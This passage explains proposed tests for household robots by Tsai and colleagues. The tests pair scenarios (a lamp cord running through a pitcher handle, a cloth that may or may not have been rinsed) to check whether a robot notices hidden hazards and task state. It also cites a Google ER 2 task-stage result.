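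ASIMOV varies the context of an instruction, as with the chainsaw, but describes that context in words. In Tsai and colleagues' test, the robot has to discover the difference itself. If it can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, they want it to look from another angle or ask the user before touching the lamp. A fair scoring system would therefore give the robot credit for checking in both runs and penalise it for moving the lamp without knowing where the cord went, even if the pitcher was undamaged.

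The pairs can also help locate a failure. If the robot never detects that the cord connects the two objects, the fault is in its scene recognition. If it detects the connection and still drags the pitcher to the floor, the fault comes later, in predicting the effect of moving the lamp, turning that prediction into a limit, or enforcing the limit.

Another of their tests varies what happened earlier. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse the cloth. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same in every run, but in some runs the robot finished rinsing and checked the result, in others it was interrupted, and in others its task record merely lists the cloth as clean. The experimenters then measure how much paint ends up on a piece of white fabric. They can also add a similar-looking cloth nearby to test whether the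 robot keeps track of the right one.

Tsai and colleagues have proposed these tests but not yet reported results. The cloth test could be difficult for current models because it depends on knowing whether a job is finished. When Google asked ER 2 to sort video frames into five stages of a task, from just started to nearly done, it chose the right stage 57.4% of the time, more often than any rival model in Google's comparison.
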